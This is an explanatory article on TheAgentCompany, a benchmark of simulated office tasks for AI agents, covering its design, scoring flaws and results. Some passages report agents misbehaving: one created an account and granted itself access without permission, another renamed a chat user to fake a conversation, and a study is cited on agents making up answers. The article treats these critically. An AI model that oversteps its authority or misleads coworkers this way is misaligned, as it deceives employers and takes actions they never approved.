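# TheAgentCompany: measuring AI agents on realistic workplace tasks

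## Why a simulated company was built in 2024, and what it contains

TheAgentCompany tests how much ordinary office work an AI system can do on its own. The system works in a simulated software company on 175 tasks, which range from setting up a database server to filling in a tax form. Frank Xu, Graham Neubig and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, released it in December 2024.

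TheAgentCompany tests agents. An agent is a language model, an AI system trained to produce text, that acts on a computer in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as a click or a typed command, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. A language model alone can draft an email but can't send it. The software around the model, called the agent framework, supplies a browser and a terminal (a window for typed commands) and records past steps. Xu's group mostly used OpenHands, an open-source framework.

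A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of scoring, so people can use it to compare one agent with another, or this year's agents with last year's.

### The dispute behind the project

By late 2024, informed people disagreed widely about how agents would affect employment. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) opens with that disagreement, noting that some people had claimed most human labour might be automatable within a couple of years. It cites a November 2024 interview with Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and an early study of the American labour market.

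*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks of around 80% of US workers, and at least half the tasks of around 19%. The study is weak support for the claim because a task that AI affects may still need a person to do it, and the study explicitly made no prediction about timing.

On the sceptical side, Xu and colleagues cite researchers who argued that language models cannot truly reason or cope with unfamiliar problems. They also cite an October 2024 Bloomberg report in which the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu put the share of jobs that AI could do at 5%. They think the two sides disagreed so much partly because there were no objective tests of everyday work to show what agents could speed up and what they could not do.

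Open Philanthropy, the American grant-maker that funded the work and has since been renamed Coefficient Giving, had made much the same diagnosis a year before. By November 2023 it was inviting proposals for new agent benchmarks. It wrote that some experts expected agents to outperform human professionals at virtually all tasks within five to twenty years, while others expected a modest effect on a few sectors before the technology ran into fundamental limits. Existing benchmarks did little to reduce this disagreement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, sceptical and worried experts made the same forecasts for scores on two standard question-and-answer tests, but their debates about catastrophic risk still produced little agreement.

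The funder wanted a high score to make sceptics more open to the idea that agents could soon automate large parts of important professions, and a low score to reassure, for the time being, people who feared imminent catastrophe. It mainly looked for three properties. First, the tasks should have construct validity, meaning that the score should closely track what it is meant to measure, in this case the effect of agents on the real world. Second, the hardest tasks should be consequential, the kind that take a professional a few hours or more. Third, scores should rise gradually as agents improve, for instance through partial credit, so that people would have warning before agents mastered the benchmark.

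Open Philanthropy, which funded this work, classified it under risks from advanced AI. A capable agent might replace workers, and it might also carry out a fraud from start to finish, whereas a chatbot could only give advice about one. Open Philanthropy also considered the objection that better benchmarks could speed up the development of dangerous systems, but judged that the benefits were larger.

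The call asked for projects "benchmarking LLM [large language model] agents on consequential real-world tasks", a phrase that the subtitle of *TheAgentCompany* repeats almost word for word. It closed in July 2024 after $25 million in grants. Of that, Open Philanthropy recommended $547,452 for Neubig's group to build a benchmark of web-based tasks done by software engineers, managers and accountants. Good Ventures, a foundation, dates the award to March 2024 in its record of the grant, *Carnegie Mellon University — Benchmark for Web-Based Tasks*. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, published the paper in 2025.

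### What earlier tests left out

Neubig had already helped build WebArena, one of the best-known agent benchmarks. Its 812 tasks, such as cancelling an order or finding the café nearest to a library, are carried out on self-contained copies of websites. Open Philanthropy complained that even a perfect score on tests of this kind would leave people unsure how close agents were to doing anything more important.

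Other benchmarks were closer to paid work, but each covered only a small part of it. In SWE-bench, an agent repairs reported faults in real software projects. In WorkArena, it operates a commercial business platform. In τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench"), it handles customer-service requests for a shop or an airline, which requires talking to someone. Xu and colleagues compared these and more than a dozen others on the features they considered important. The table shows their ratings of the four just described and of their own benchmark.

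| Benchmark | Kind of work | Varied real-world work | Contact with other people (simulated) | Long tasks with partial credit | Self-hosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | Web browsing | No | No | No | Yes |
| SWE-bench | Software repair | No | No | No | Yes |
| WorkArena | Business software | Yes | No | No | No |
| τ-bench | Retail and airline service | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| TheAgentCompany | Six kinds of office work | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

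Self-hosting lets a research group run the whole environment on its own machines. Public websites change from month to month, so scores from tests that use them are hard to compare across years. In Warehouse Automation's *Worst Employees You'll Never Hire*, a repost of a 2025 news article from Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science, Neubig explains that other researchers could not repeat an experiment that put an agent in a real company. With a fake company, they can run it "over and over and over."

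Open Philanthropy, which funded the work, had said it would gladly give up exact reproducibility and cheap, objective marking in exchange for more consequential tasks. Xu and colleagues instead kept the environment reproducible and had programs do the marking. They acknowledge that this made their tasks more straightforward, because a program has to be able to check the results. None of the tasks involves designing a system architecture or thinking up a new product.

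Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) partly checked the claim to breadth in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, which Neubig also co-wrote. They used a language model to match tasks from 43 benchmarks to O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and their tasks. TheAgentCompany's tasks fell into seven of O\*NET's 23 job families (30.4%), compared with three for SWE-bench and nine for WebArena, which Xu and colleagues had criticized for its lack of connection to real occupations.

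A single task is enough to count a family as covered, so the measure favors benchmarks whose tasks are scattered across many families. TheAgentCompany did much better on skills, such as gathering information or coordinating with others, covering 56.1% of them. Among the 43 benchmarks, only GDPval, a 2025 benchmark of professional tasks, covered more, at 58.5%. WebArena covered 43.9% and SWE-bench 17.1%. TheAgentCompany's tasks therefore require a wide range of skills but represent a fairly small part of the economy.

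### Choosing the company

Xu and colleagues did not begin with a software company in mind, at least as they describe the process. They began with O\*NET and looked for occupations that employ a large number of people. For each, they multiplied the number of workers by the median salary, which gives a rough estimate of what the work is worth in total:

value of an occupation ≈ number of workers × median salary

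General managers, registered nurses, software developers and financial managers all ranked high. The benchmark runs entirely on a computer, so the researchers then removed occupations with a lot of physical work, including nursing. The remaining kinds of work could plausibly occur together in a software company.

The procedure narrows the choice of company but doesn't settle it, since a bank or an insurer also employs managers, developers and finance staff. Carnegie Mellon's article mentions a more practical reason, which is that the research team understood the jobs of computer scientists and software engineers well. Wang and colleagues found that agent benchmarks in general concentrate heavily on computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of American employment, and give very little attention to management and law, where most tasks are also digital. They attribute this largely to convenience,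 since programming tasks are easy to state and check.

TheAgentCompany also leans towards programming, though less than most benchmarks. Of its 175 tasks, 69 are in software engineering, 29 in human resources, 28 in project management, 15 in administration, 14 in data science and 12 in finance, with 8 that fit none of these departments. Within each department, the researchers chose tasks with a clear goal and did not try to cover everything a person in the job does, so they warn against using the scores to predict what will happen to whole jobs.

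### Inside the company

The agent gets a browser, a code editor and a Linux terminal, the equivalent of a work laptop. They run in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where a mistaken command cannot damage the computer running the test.

From there the agent can reach the company's internal websites. There are four, each an open-source counterpart of a product that many offices pay for:

- GitLab holds the company's code and its technical wiki, much as GitHub would. 71 tasks require it.
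- ownCloud stores and shares documents and spreadsheets, in the manner of Google Drive. 70 tasks require it.
- Plane tracks who is working on what, as Jira does, and 17 tasks require it.
- RocketChat is the company chat, a stand-in for Slack. 79 tasks require it.

These counts add up to 237, well over the 175 tasks, because many tasks use more than one site. In one, the agent has to find the unfinished items of a work cycle in Plane, move them to the next cycle, notify the people responsible in RocketChat, fetch code from GitLab, run a check on it and upload a report to ownCloud. Xu and colleagues stress this difference from earlier tests, which seldom required more than one application at a time. They also left in some ordinary nuisances, such as pop-up windows and software that does not install cleanly.

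The simulated company sells databases, search software and AI tools, and its sites are filled with data from the real open-source projects that serve as its products: JanusGraph and RisingWave (databases), OpenSearch (a search engine), Colly (a tool for collecting web pages), Node-RED (a system for building applications with little code), and llama.cpp and OpenHands (AI tools). OpenHands can also run the agents being tested. Co-authors with experience of the relevant jobs wrote the rest of the company's material, including an employee handbook, a payroll structure, a budget document, and a list of goals for the third quarter of 2024. Researchers can reset all of it to the same starting state before each run.

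The company's staff roster has 18 entries. The first is the agent under test, whose role, responsibilities and projects are all listed as "All". The other 17 are simulated co-workers, played by a language model, whom the agent can message in RocketChat. Xu and colleagues built them on Sotopia, an existing platform for simulating human characters, and gave each a name, role, duties and projects. For example, Sarah Johnson, 42, is chief technology officer and oversees every technical project, and David Wong, 45, is finance director and handles budgets and financial reports. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024 version) plays all 17 in every experiment, so that differences in score come from the agent and not from its co-workers.

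The colleagues matter because they hold information that the task description leaves out. In the tax-form task, most of the answers are in two company files, but two questions are ambiguous, and the agent is supposed to notice this and ask David Wong. Another task is to arrange a meeting between Emily Zhou, who is free on Wednesday and Thursday, and Liu Qiang, who is free only on Thursday. The agent has to ask both of them, work out the common day, propose an hour and get each to agree. In a third task, the agent collects equipment requests, finds that they exceed the department's budget and has to persuade a colleague to ask for less.

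A language model playing a colleague can get things wrong, and the agent may then fail through no fault of its own. Xu and colleagues examined an early version of the 41 tasks that involve simulated colleagues and found one faulty conversation, which they traced to an ambiguous role description and fixed. This may slightly understate the problem. In a conversation they quote to make a different point, the simulated Alex tells the agent that Chen Xinyi is on the frontend team, which builds what users see, but the roster lists her as the human resources manager. There is a frontend engineer with a similar name, Jessica Chen. This looks like a small error by the model, which would do no harm if the agent only needed to know whom to contact next, but would do more if the detail itself went into a report.

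### Making the tasks

Twenty computer science students, software engineers and project managers wrote every task by hand. The work took about 3,000 person-hours over more than two months, or roughly 17 hours per task. For each task, they wrote instructions in plain English and divided the work into checkpoints, which are milestones worth a set number of points. They also added any files or messages still missing from the company's sites and programmed evaluators to check whether the agent had reached each checkpoint. Neubig said they tried to set the tasks so that "no one could do them all", which would leave room for later agents to improve.

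The amount of professional knowledge behind the tasks varied by department. Ten working software engineers contributed to the 69 engineering tasks. They ranged from junior developers to managers and worked at start-ups, large technology firms and financial institutions. One professional from project management and one from data science helped with the tasks in their fields. Two senior administrative staff with experience in administration, human resources and finance helped with all three. No accountant or financial manager is mentioned, although financial managers were among the occupations that had led to the choice of setting. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that most of the content came from introspection by people who knew such workplaces, and that it may not quite match what companies do. This risk seems smallest for the engineering tasks.

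The tasks then went through several rounds of checks. Each contributor had to supply a screenshot showing that the evaluator worked and gave full marks to a successful attempt. A panel of lead authors reviewed the code before a task went into the benchmark. At the end, people rechecked every task's data, evaluator and scoring, and someone who had not written the tasks compared the points across all of them to check that they reflected the importance of each step. Testers also completed every task themselves, in ten minutes to several hours, so all 175 are possible.

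These checks are good at catching tasks that nobody can pass, but less good at catching an evaluator that accepts one correct answer and rejects another, because the screenshot requires only one successful attempt. Programmers ran into this problem when they later adapted the benchmark for Inspect Evals, an open-source collection of AI tests, starting with ten tasks. The Inspect Evals documentation for *The Agent Company* lists problems with the original scoring. Some evaluators compared text so literally that a correct answer failed over a small difference in formatting. At least one, for an exam-grading task, withheld points for results that the instructions had never requested. Where the programmers found such faults, they wrote an improved scoring method and kept the original for comparison with published results.

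## How a task is run and scored

Scripts prepare the company's websites and the agent's workspace, and then the agent receives its instructions. In one of the simpler tasks, the agent has to open the Analytics page in Plane (the company's task tracker), collect six figures such as the number of unassigned issues, and post a summary in a RocketChat channel called #kudos. Xu and colleagues tried to write instructions that a human worker could follow without going back to the person who gave them, although the worker might have to ask coworkers for information.

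### The agent at work

In most experiments, the agent was CodeAct, the main agent of the OpenHands framework. It can run terminal commands and Python code, or operate a web browser with simple commands for navigating, clicking, typing and scrolling. Before each action, the language model receives the history of the run and the result of the last action, called an observation.

After a terminal command, the agent sees the command's output. After a browser action, it sees mainly the page's accessibility tree, a text outline of the buttons, links and fields. Because the agent works from this outline, an obstacle that a person would barely notice can stop it. On many tasks that used ownCloud, the file-sharing site, the agent got stuck because it failed to click the "x" that closes a welcome pop-up.

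A score therefore depends on the framework as well as the model. *TheMCPCompany* (Esfandiarpoor, Bach and colleagues, 2025) measured the browser's effect by replacing it with ready-made tools, each of which performs one operation in one of the company's applications, such as sending a chat message. Given a small set of tools sufficient for each task, six models scored 13.79 points higher on average than they did with OpenHands' text-based browser. This is the most favorable case, since in practice nobody picks out the right tools in advance.

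A run ends when the agent submits its work or runs out of steps, which are calls to the language model. Inspect Evals limits its version to 100 messages per run, to match the original. Xu and colleagues also record the number of steps and their cost, which they calculate from the amount of text the model reads and writes, at the provider's prices.

### Checkpoints and points

After the run, evaluators, most of which are short Python programs, assess each checkpoint. They check the files in the agent's workspace, the state of the company's websites and the messages exchanged with colleagues. Some also check the record of the run, for example for which pages the agent visited.

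A checkpoint can test whether the agent took a required action, whether its data are correct, or whether it communicated with colleagues as required. The Plane task has one of each, and the agent earns one point for opening the Analytics page, three for collecting all the required figures and one for sharing the summary in #kudos. In other tasks, the agent must consult a particular person to pass the communication checkpoint.

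Xu and colleagues turn the points into two measures. The full completion rate is the share of tasks in which the agent passed every checkpoint. The partial completion score also gives credit for unfinished work. For a single task it is:

partial completion score = 0.5 × (points earned / total points) + 0.5 × (1 if every checkpoint passed, otherwise 0)

The benchmark's overall score is the average of its task scores. Half the credit for each task is given only for finishing it completely, so an agent that misses even one point scores below 50% on that task.

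Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the earlier task of closing a work cycle for RisingWave, one of the company's databases. In their example, the agent starts well but then fails to run a script that measures code coverage, the share of the code that the project's tests execute.

| Checkpoint in the RisingWave task | Points earned | Points available |
|---|---|---|
| Move unfinished items to the next work cycle | 2 | 2 |
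| Notify the people responsible | 1 | 1 |
| Fetch the code and run the coverage script | 1 | 2 |
| Write a report and share it on ownCloud | 0 | 2 |
| Revise the report after the project manager's feedback | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 8 |

The agent has half the points but has not finished the task, so it scores 0.5 × 4/8 = 25%. If it had done everything except revise the report, it would have earned seven points and scored 0.5 × 7/8 = 43.75%. With the eighth point, it would have scored 100%. Each of the first seven points adds 6.25 percentage points to the score, and the last adds 56.25.

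This large increase in score for the final point suits a test of automation, because an employer who must find and finish the missing part saves less work than seven points out of eight might suggest. It also makes the score sensitive to grading mistakes. If an evaluator wrongly withholds one point from a perfect run of the RisingWave task, the agent loses more than half its score, and the task no longer counts towards the full completion rate.

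Partial credit has the opposite effect on weak agents, which can collect points for easy first steps. In one engineering task, the agent has to set up JanusGraph, another of the company's databases, and run it as a local server. It earns one point for cloning the code (copying it from GitLab to the workspace), three for building the program and two for a working server. Building is worth the most because the agent has to work out that it must change a configuration file to skip one stage of the build. An agent that copies the code and gets no further earns one point of six:

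0.5 × 1/6 ≈ 8.3%

Copying the code takes a single command and still leaves the company without a database server. An agent that also builds the program but can't start the server scores 33.3%. This partial credit explains why Amazon's Nova Pro, one of the weakest models in the original experiments, had a partial completion score of 5.7% even though it completed only 1.7% of the tasks.

The two published measures also give the average share of points an agent earned, which is twice the partial completion score minus the full completion rate. The best agent of December 2024 had a partial completion score of 34.4% and a full completion rate of 24.0%, so it earned about 45% of the points on an average task. On the tasks it failed to complete, it earned about 27%. Inspect Evals reports the pass-or-fail result and checkpoint progress separately, which makes this calculation unnecessary.

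### When the agent has to ask

The tax-form task uses Form 6765, which American companies file to claim a tax credit for research. The agent fills in Section B using the official instructions. The task description includes an instruction to ask David Wong, the finance director, about ambiguous questions, but does not identify which questions are ambiguous.

The agent earns five points if all 16 answers are correct, and three for asking Wong about the two ambiguous ones. An agent that guessed both correctly without contacting him would score 31.25%. One that asked him but filled in the form incorrectly would score 18.75% if it got no partial credit for the form.

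The first checkpoint has definite right answers, which a simple program can check. The second is harder to check automatically, because the agent's questions and the replies from Wong, who is played by a language model, can vary widely. For checkpoints like this, Xu and colleagues use a language model as the judge and give it a written marking guide or a reference answer.

### The language model as judge

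The version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that simulates the colleagues also helps grade 51 of the 175 tasks (29%). The same model powered the best agent of December 2024, so in some tasks it helped grade its own output. Nobody has shown that this raised the agent's score, but using a different model as the judge would have ruled out the possibility.

Xu and colleagues argue that concerns about the language-model judge "should be dismissed" because it mostly does simple extraction and classification, which earlier research found language models do precisely. The evaluators check for keywords first and use the model only as a fallback. Three to five contributors reviewed and tested these evaluators. If an evaluator scores an intermediate step incorrectly, a correct final result still earns full credit.

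These precautions are sensible, but they do not measure how often the judge is right. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for such tests, which includes evidence that a model used as a judge is accurate, gives consistent verdicts when rerun, and agrees with people. Xu and colleagues cite a general finding about accuracy but give no figures for their own 51 tasks. In the RisingWave task, the judge has to assess whether a report is clear and complete and whether the agent took the manager's feedback into account, and people could reasonably disagree about that.

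Checking for keywords first also protects against only one kind of error. If the model grades an answer only when the keywords are missing, a correct answer in unusual words can still pass, but a wrong answer that contains the keywords passes without the model checking it. Zhu and colleagues warn about answers that contain the expected word next to a "not", and about agents that list every possible answer. They found a similar problem in the airline part of τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, where an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks because some requests were impossible and doing nothing counted as correctly refusing them.

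### Unpredictable colleagues

The simulated colleagues also add uncertainty to the scores. Xu and colleagues found only one faulty conversation with them, but even a conversation without faults can affect a score. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), a study of how agents make things up, describes a run in which the agent wrote to Sarah Johnson, the chief technology officer, about some code repositories. She unexpectedly asked how long they would be offline.

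A real manager might well ask that, and TheAgentCompany treats the question as realistic. But an agent that doesn't know the answer must either say so or make one up, and in another run Johnson might not ask at all. The same task can therefore be harder in one run than in another, and a single run per task isn't enough to separate this kind of luck from skill.

Research groups have also used different models to play the colleagues. *Learning on the Job* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o when testing MUSE, an agent framework that keeps notes on what worked in earlier tasks and set a new record on the benchmark. GPT-4o may play a more or less helpful colleague than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so part of any difference in scores between MUSE and earlier agents could come from the change in the colleagues' model.

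### Valid solutions that the evaluators reject

Yang and colleagues also report that some task descriptions are ambiguous or inaccurate, and that some evaluators do not accept all valid solutions, so plausible strategies lose points. They describe two cases.

In the first, the agent had to ask three colleagues of Liu Qiang, the quality assurance engineer, for feedback on his performance. The evaluator checked for a separate conversation with each of them. MUSE instead questioned all three in a group chat and combined their answers into what Yang and colleagues describe as an accurate evaluation. The scoring did not account for this approach.

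Yang and colleagues call the group chat an innovation, and it did save time. A human resources manager might disagree, because people tend to be less frank about a co-worker when others can read what they write. Still, if the task requires private conversations, the instructions should include that requirement. The case also casts doubt on the override that Xu and colleagues describe. The override is meant to correct this situation, in which the final evaluation was sound and the supposed mistake was in an intermediate step.

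The second case is a project management task in which the agent had to create an issue, a record of work to be done, for RisingWave in GitLab. It started with the name of one colleague, Li Ming, and had to find two others through him to get all the details. The instructions implied that the issue should be assigned to Li Ming, but the task's creators had not given him a GitLab account. After more than 100 actions, MUSE had created an account for him, added him to the project and assigned him the issue.

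The missing account is clearly a mistake in the task. It's less clear that MUSE's solution deserves Yang and colleagues' praise for exceeding the objectives. Many employers let only an administrator create accounts and grant access to the company's code, so a careful employee would probably have asked first. An evaluator that checks only the finished issue can't detect whether the agent showed initiative or overstepped its authority.

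Two cases out of 175 tasks do not show how common such problems are, and Yang and colleagues give no count. Esfandiarpoor and colleagues found a related problem across the benchmark. Its task descriptions and evaluators assumed that agents used a browser, so the team had to revise them before it could fairly test agents that used other tools. For example, the Plane task's first checkpoint rewards opening the Analytics page, but an agent that got the same six figures directly from Plane's database would have no reason to open that page.

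Rigid grading can also make a task look impossible. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises treating a score of zero over many attempts as a warning that the task or its grader may be broken, before concluding that the agent is incapable. The Inspect Evals documentation compares two models on 34 tasks, one tested with the original benchmark and the other with the adapted version. Both models scored zero on 12 of the tasks, including grading exams and answering numerical questions about data. The programmers had identified faults in the original scoring of those two tasks, so the zeros on them are weak evidence of what the agents could do.

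Other zeros reflect real difficulty. Yang and colleagues picked 12 tasks on which most earlier agents had scored almost nothing, after checking each by hand to exclude obvious errors. MUSE then averaged 33% on them, so a better agent could score on at least some of those tasks.

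## Completion rates from December 2024 to October 2025

The best agent completed 24.0% of TheAgentCompany's 175 tasks when the benchmark came out in December 2024. By October 2025, the highest published rate on the original tasks was 41.1%. The table lists the main results and, for contrast, two weaker models from the first release. Steps and cost are averages per task.

| Date | Agent framework | Model | Full completion rate | Partial completion score | Steps | Cost |
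|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | OpenHands | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.0% | 34.4% | 29.2 | $6.3 |
| December 2024 | OpenHands | GPT-4o | 8.6% | 16.7% | 14.6 | $1.3 |
| December 2024 | OpenHands | Llama 3.1 405B | 7.4% | 14.1% | 23.0 | $3.2 |
| 2025 (revised paper) | OpenHands | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.3% | 39.3% | 27.2 | $4.2 |
| June 2025 | OpenHands-Versa | Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.1% | 43.2% | Not reported | $1.6 |
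| October 2025 | MUSE | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.1% | 51.8% | Not reported | Not reported |

Xu and colleagues ran the four OpenHands agents themselves. Llama 3.1 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download it from its developer, Meta. All of these models date from 2024 or 2025. The research literature does not appear to include results for any 2026 model on the 175 tasks, so the latest record is from October 2025 and does not show what agents can do at the end of 2026.

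The cost per completed task also fell, from about $26 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about $14 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about $5 for Claude Sonnet 4 in OpenHands-Versa. These figures are the average cost divided by the full completion rate.

A low cost per attempt can mean that an agent gave up. GPT-4o stopped after about 15 steps on average, and Xu's group thought it was better than Llama 3.1 405B at abandoning tasks that were clearly beyond it. Llama cost more than twice as much per task and completed slightly fewer tasks. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 40 steps, partly because it got stuck in loops or explored aimlessly, but its steps were cheap, so each task cost only about $0.60. It completed 11.4% of the tasks.

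### How much of a score is chance

Gemini 2.5 Pro's 30.3% is 53 tasks out of 175. If the tasks were a random sample of similar office work, the usual 95% margin of error would be:

1.96 × √(0.303 × 0.697 / 175) ≈ 0.07, or 7 percentage points

Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 11 more tasks than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a gain of about 6 points that could be due to chance. The rise from 24.0% to 41.1% was 30 tasks, which is too large for chance to explain. The margin of error is rough, because people chose the tasks by hand and all the agents attempted the same ones. A task-by-task comparison of two agents would be more precise.

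The calculation also leaves out variation between runs, which few groups have measured because runs are expensive. A full run of OpenHands-Versa took about 54 hours and, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, cost roughly $650.

### Results by job and by website

Gemini 2.5 Pro's results varied widely between departments.

| Department | Tasks | Tasks completed | Full completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project management | 28 | 11 | 39.3% |
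| Software engineering | 69 | 26 | 37.7% |
| Human resources | 29 | 10 | 34.5% |
| Data science | 14 | 2 | 14.3% |
| Administration | 15 | 2 | 13.3% |
| Other | 8 | 1 | 12.5% |
| Finance | 12 | 1 | 8.3% |

Each finance task accounts for 8.3 percentage points of the department's completion rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0% in finance and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 8.3%, but this one-task difference doesn't show that the older model was better at finance tasks.

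Combining categories gives a more reliable comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 5 of 41 tasks (12%) in data science, administration and finance, compared with 47 of 126 (37%) in project management, software and human resources. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a similar gap, completing 3 of 41 (7%) and 38 of 126 (30%).

Many people would find the software tasks harder, since they require more specialized training than collecting information for a spreadsheet. Xu and colleagues suggest that AI developers have concentrated on programming because well-known benchmarks measure it and plenty of public code is available to train on. Administrative and financial records are usually private. Xu and colleagues did not test this hypothesis about developers' priorities.

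Some of the weakness in finance may also come from trouble with opening and editing files. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 41.2% of the tasks that require Plane, 33.8% of those that require GitLab and 29.1% of those that require RocketChat, but only 12.9% of those that require ownCloud, where the company keeps its documents and spreadsheets. Eight of the 13 agents in the revised paper completed none of the 70 ownCloud tasks. Xu's group blames these failures on the complicated interface of web-based office software.

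A later experiment fits this explanation. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) tested GPT-4o in OpenHands on the 12 finance tasks and on 12 new wealth-management tasks. Its accuracy was between 0 and 33% on most of the original tasks. On the new ones, it earned 24 of 49 points but fully completed only two of the tasks. The new tasks may have been easier, but they were also about finance.

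Xu and colleagues also conclude from the RocketChat results that language models lack communication skills. The results support this more strongly for weak models than for strong ones. GPT-4o completed 5.1% of the RocketChat tasks, compared with 8.6% of all tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well on the RocketChat tasks as on the whole benchmark, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly better on them (29.1%) than overall (26.3%).

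### Mistakes a person would be unlikely to make

In one task, the agent asked Alex, a simulated colleague, whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex recommended Chen Xinyi. The agent then decided it had finished and never contacted her. This is the conversation in which Alex got Chen's job wrong, but the agent needed only her name to contact her.

Xu's group also tried OWL RolePlay, a framework that divides the work among several agents and uses images of web pages. The welcome pop-up in ownCloud, which often stopped OpenHands, was less of a problem for OWL RolePlay, but this framework clicked on the wrong things more often and had more difficulty navigating complicated pages.

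OWL RolePlay, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, completed only 4.0% of the tasks. Its main agent delegated browsing to another agent, which often ran out of steps. When the main agent sent it back with a revised plan, the browsing agent often failed to continue from where it had stopped.

In the most worrying mistake, an agent could not find the person it was supposed to question in RocketChat, so it renamed another user after that person. Xu and colleagues call this "deceiving oneself", though in a real company it would also have misled everyone else who used the chat. An employer might worry more about the altered account than about the unfinished task.

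### Separating the model from the framework

Soni, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Coding Agents with Multimodal Browsing are Generalist Problem Solvers*, tested how much a better framework could help. Their group, which includes Neubig, extended OpenHands to build OpenHands-Versa. OpenHands-Versa gives the model a screenshot of each web page with a labelled box around everything it can click, converts PDFs, slides and other files into text, and offers a web search tool. It also prompts the model every ten steps to summarize its progress and plan what to do next.

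With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenHands fully completed 46 tasks (26.3%) and OpenHands-Versa fully completed 54 (30.9%). Switching OpenHands-Versa to the newer Claude Sonnet 4 added another four tasks. Changing the framework made a larger difference than changing the model, but both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

It's also hard to say which addition helped. The agent rarely used web search in the simulated company, so screenshots and file reading are most likely to have helped. But the researchers tested removing each tool only on GAIA, a different benchmark made up of research questions.

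The agent could see web pages but still had trouble browsing them. In the version of the paper published in March 2026, Soni and colleagues examined 60 tasks that OpenHands-Versa had failed or on which it had done worse than OpenHands. Of the errors they found, 58.5% involved getting stuck in a loop while browsing, for example because of a pop-up or a file the agent could not locate. Misunderstanding the task, which often led the agent to stop early, accounted for 24.6%, and faulty code for 9.2%. Mistakes in dealing with colleagues, like that of the agent that ignored Alex's advice, accounted for only 7.7%.

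The March 2026 version also includes results for GPT-5, a stronger model that OpenAI released in 2025. GPT-5 did much better than the Claude models on GAIA, but in OpenHands-Versa it completed only 26.3% of TheAgentCompany's tasks, fewer than Claude Sonnet 4.

Soni's group suspects that the OpenHands-Versa framework caused GPT-5 to lose information it had found. To save space, the framework keeps only the latest web page in the model's record of the run. The Claude models usually wrote their findings in short notes, which stayed in the record. GPT-5 often put its findings in its longer private reasoning, which the framework discarded after each step. GPT-5 then repeated the same part of a task until it ran out of steps.

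Esfandiarpoor and colleagues tested GPT-5 in the standard OpenHands framework, with its text-based browser, and it completed 40.0% of the tasks. They had revised the task descriptions and evaluators, so GPT-5's two scores are not strictly comparable. But Claude Sonnet 4 scored about the same in both studies (34.9% and 33.1%), which suggests that the revisions did not make the tasks much easier and that most of the 14-point difference between GPT-5's scores came from the framework.

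### MUSE and learning from earlier tasks

MUSE, which set the record of 41.1%, used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lighter model than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Yang and colleagues designed it to work in a loop:

1. **Plan.** A planning agent divides the task into smaller jobs and sets a goal for each.
2. **Act.** It attempts a job in at most 20 actions, and can look up notes from earlier successes.
3. **Reflect.** A second agent checks whether the reported results match what the websites and files contain, whether the required files are complete, and whether any data went missing. It can open the files and websites itself.
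4. **Remember.** If the job succeeded, the second agent writes down the steps as a procedure. If it failed, it writes a diagnosis, and the planning agent revises the plan.

After the whole task, the second agent also records general lessons and advice on using each tool. The notes are ordinary text and the model does not change, so another model can use them. The advice in one note, on logging in to ownCloud, is to press Escape if a pop-up appears.

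MUSE's score is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones because MUSE had practised on part of the test. It built its memory by working through 18 of the 175 tasks three times, then used that memory to attempt all 175. Yang and colleagues' results list 72 completed tasks, including 13 of the 18 practice tasks. MUSE completed 59 of the other 157, or 37.6%. This is higher than OpenHands-Versa's 33.1%, but the difference is smaller than the margin of error, and those 157 tasks may be slightly harder on average because the practice tasks were of moderate difficulty. The MUSE test also used GPT-4o instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to play the simulated colleagues.

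Memory accounted for only part of the improvement. On the 12 especially hard tasks, all outside the practice set, MUSE's partial completion score was 33.4% with its memory and 23.7% without it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro in OpenHands scored 3.0%. The choice of tasks favors MUSE in this comparison, but the gap between 23.7% and 3.0% suggests that planning and checking helped even without memory.

The effect of checking is clearer on the 18 practice tasks. Without memory, MUSE had a partial completion score of 55.9%, which fell to 43.2% when the researchers removed the reflecting agent. Its share of the available points fell only from 66.1% to 63.5%. Since half the credit for a task depends on completing it, the reflecting agent seems to have helped MUSE mainly to finish tasks that were nearly done.

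MUSE's results by department also show that a lack of suitable training data can't be the whole reason agents are weak at office work. With a lighter model in a better framework, MUSE completed 19 more tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro had in OpenHands, but only two more in software engineering (28 versus 26). It completed 17 project management tasks versus 11, and 14 human resources tasks versus 10. In data science, administration and finance together it completed 12 versus 5, although six of the 12 were practice tasks.

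MUSE still failed some ordinary tasks. It earned none of the eight points for the tax form and only one point in the JanusGraph task, for copying the code.

### Replacing the browser with tools

One way to avoid the many failures that browsing causes is to give agents ready-made tools instead. TheMCPCompany, an October 2025 extension of the benchmark by Esfandiarpoor and colleagues, has more than 18,000 of these tools, including 1,085 for GitLab and 520 for RocketChat. Most of the others operate Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service, which the researchers added to the simulated company.

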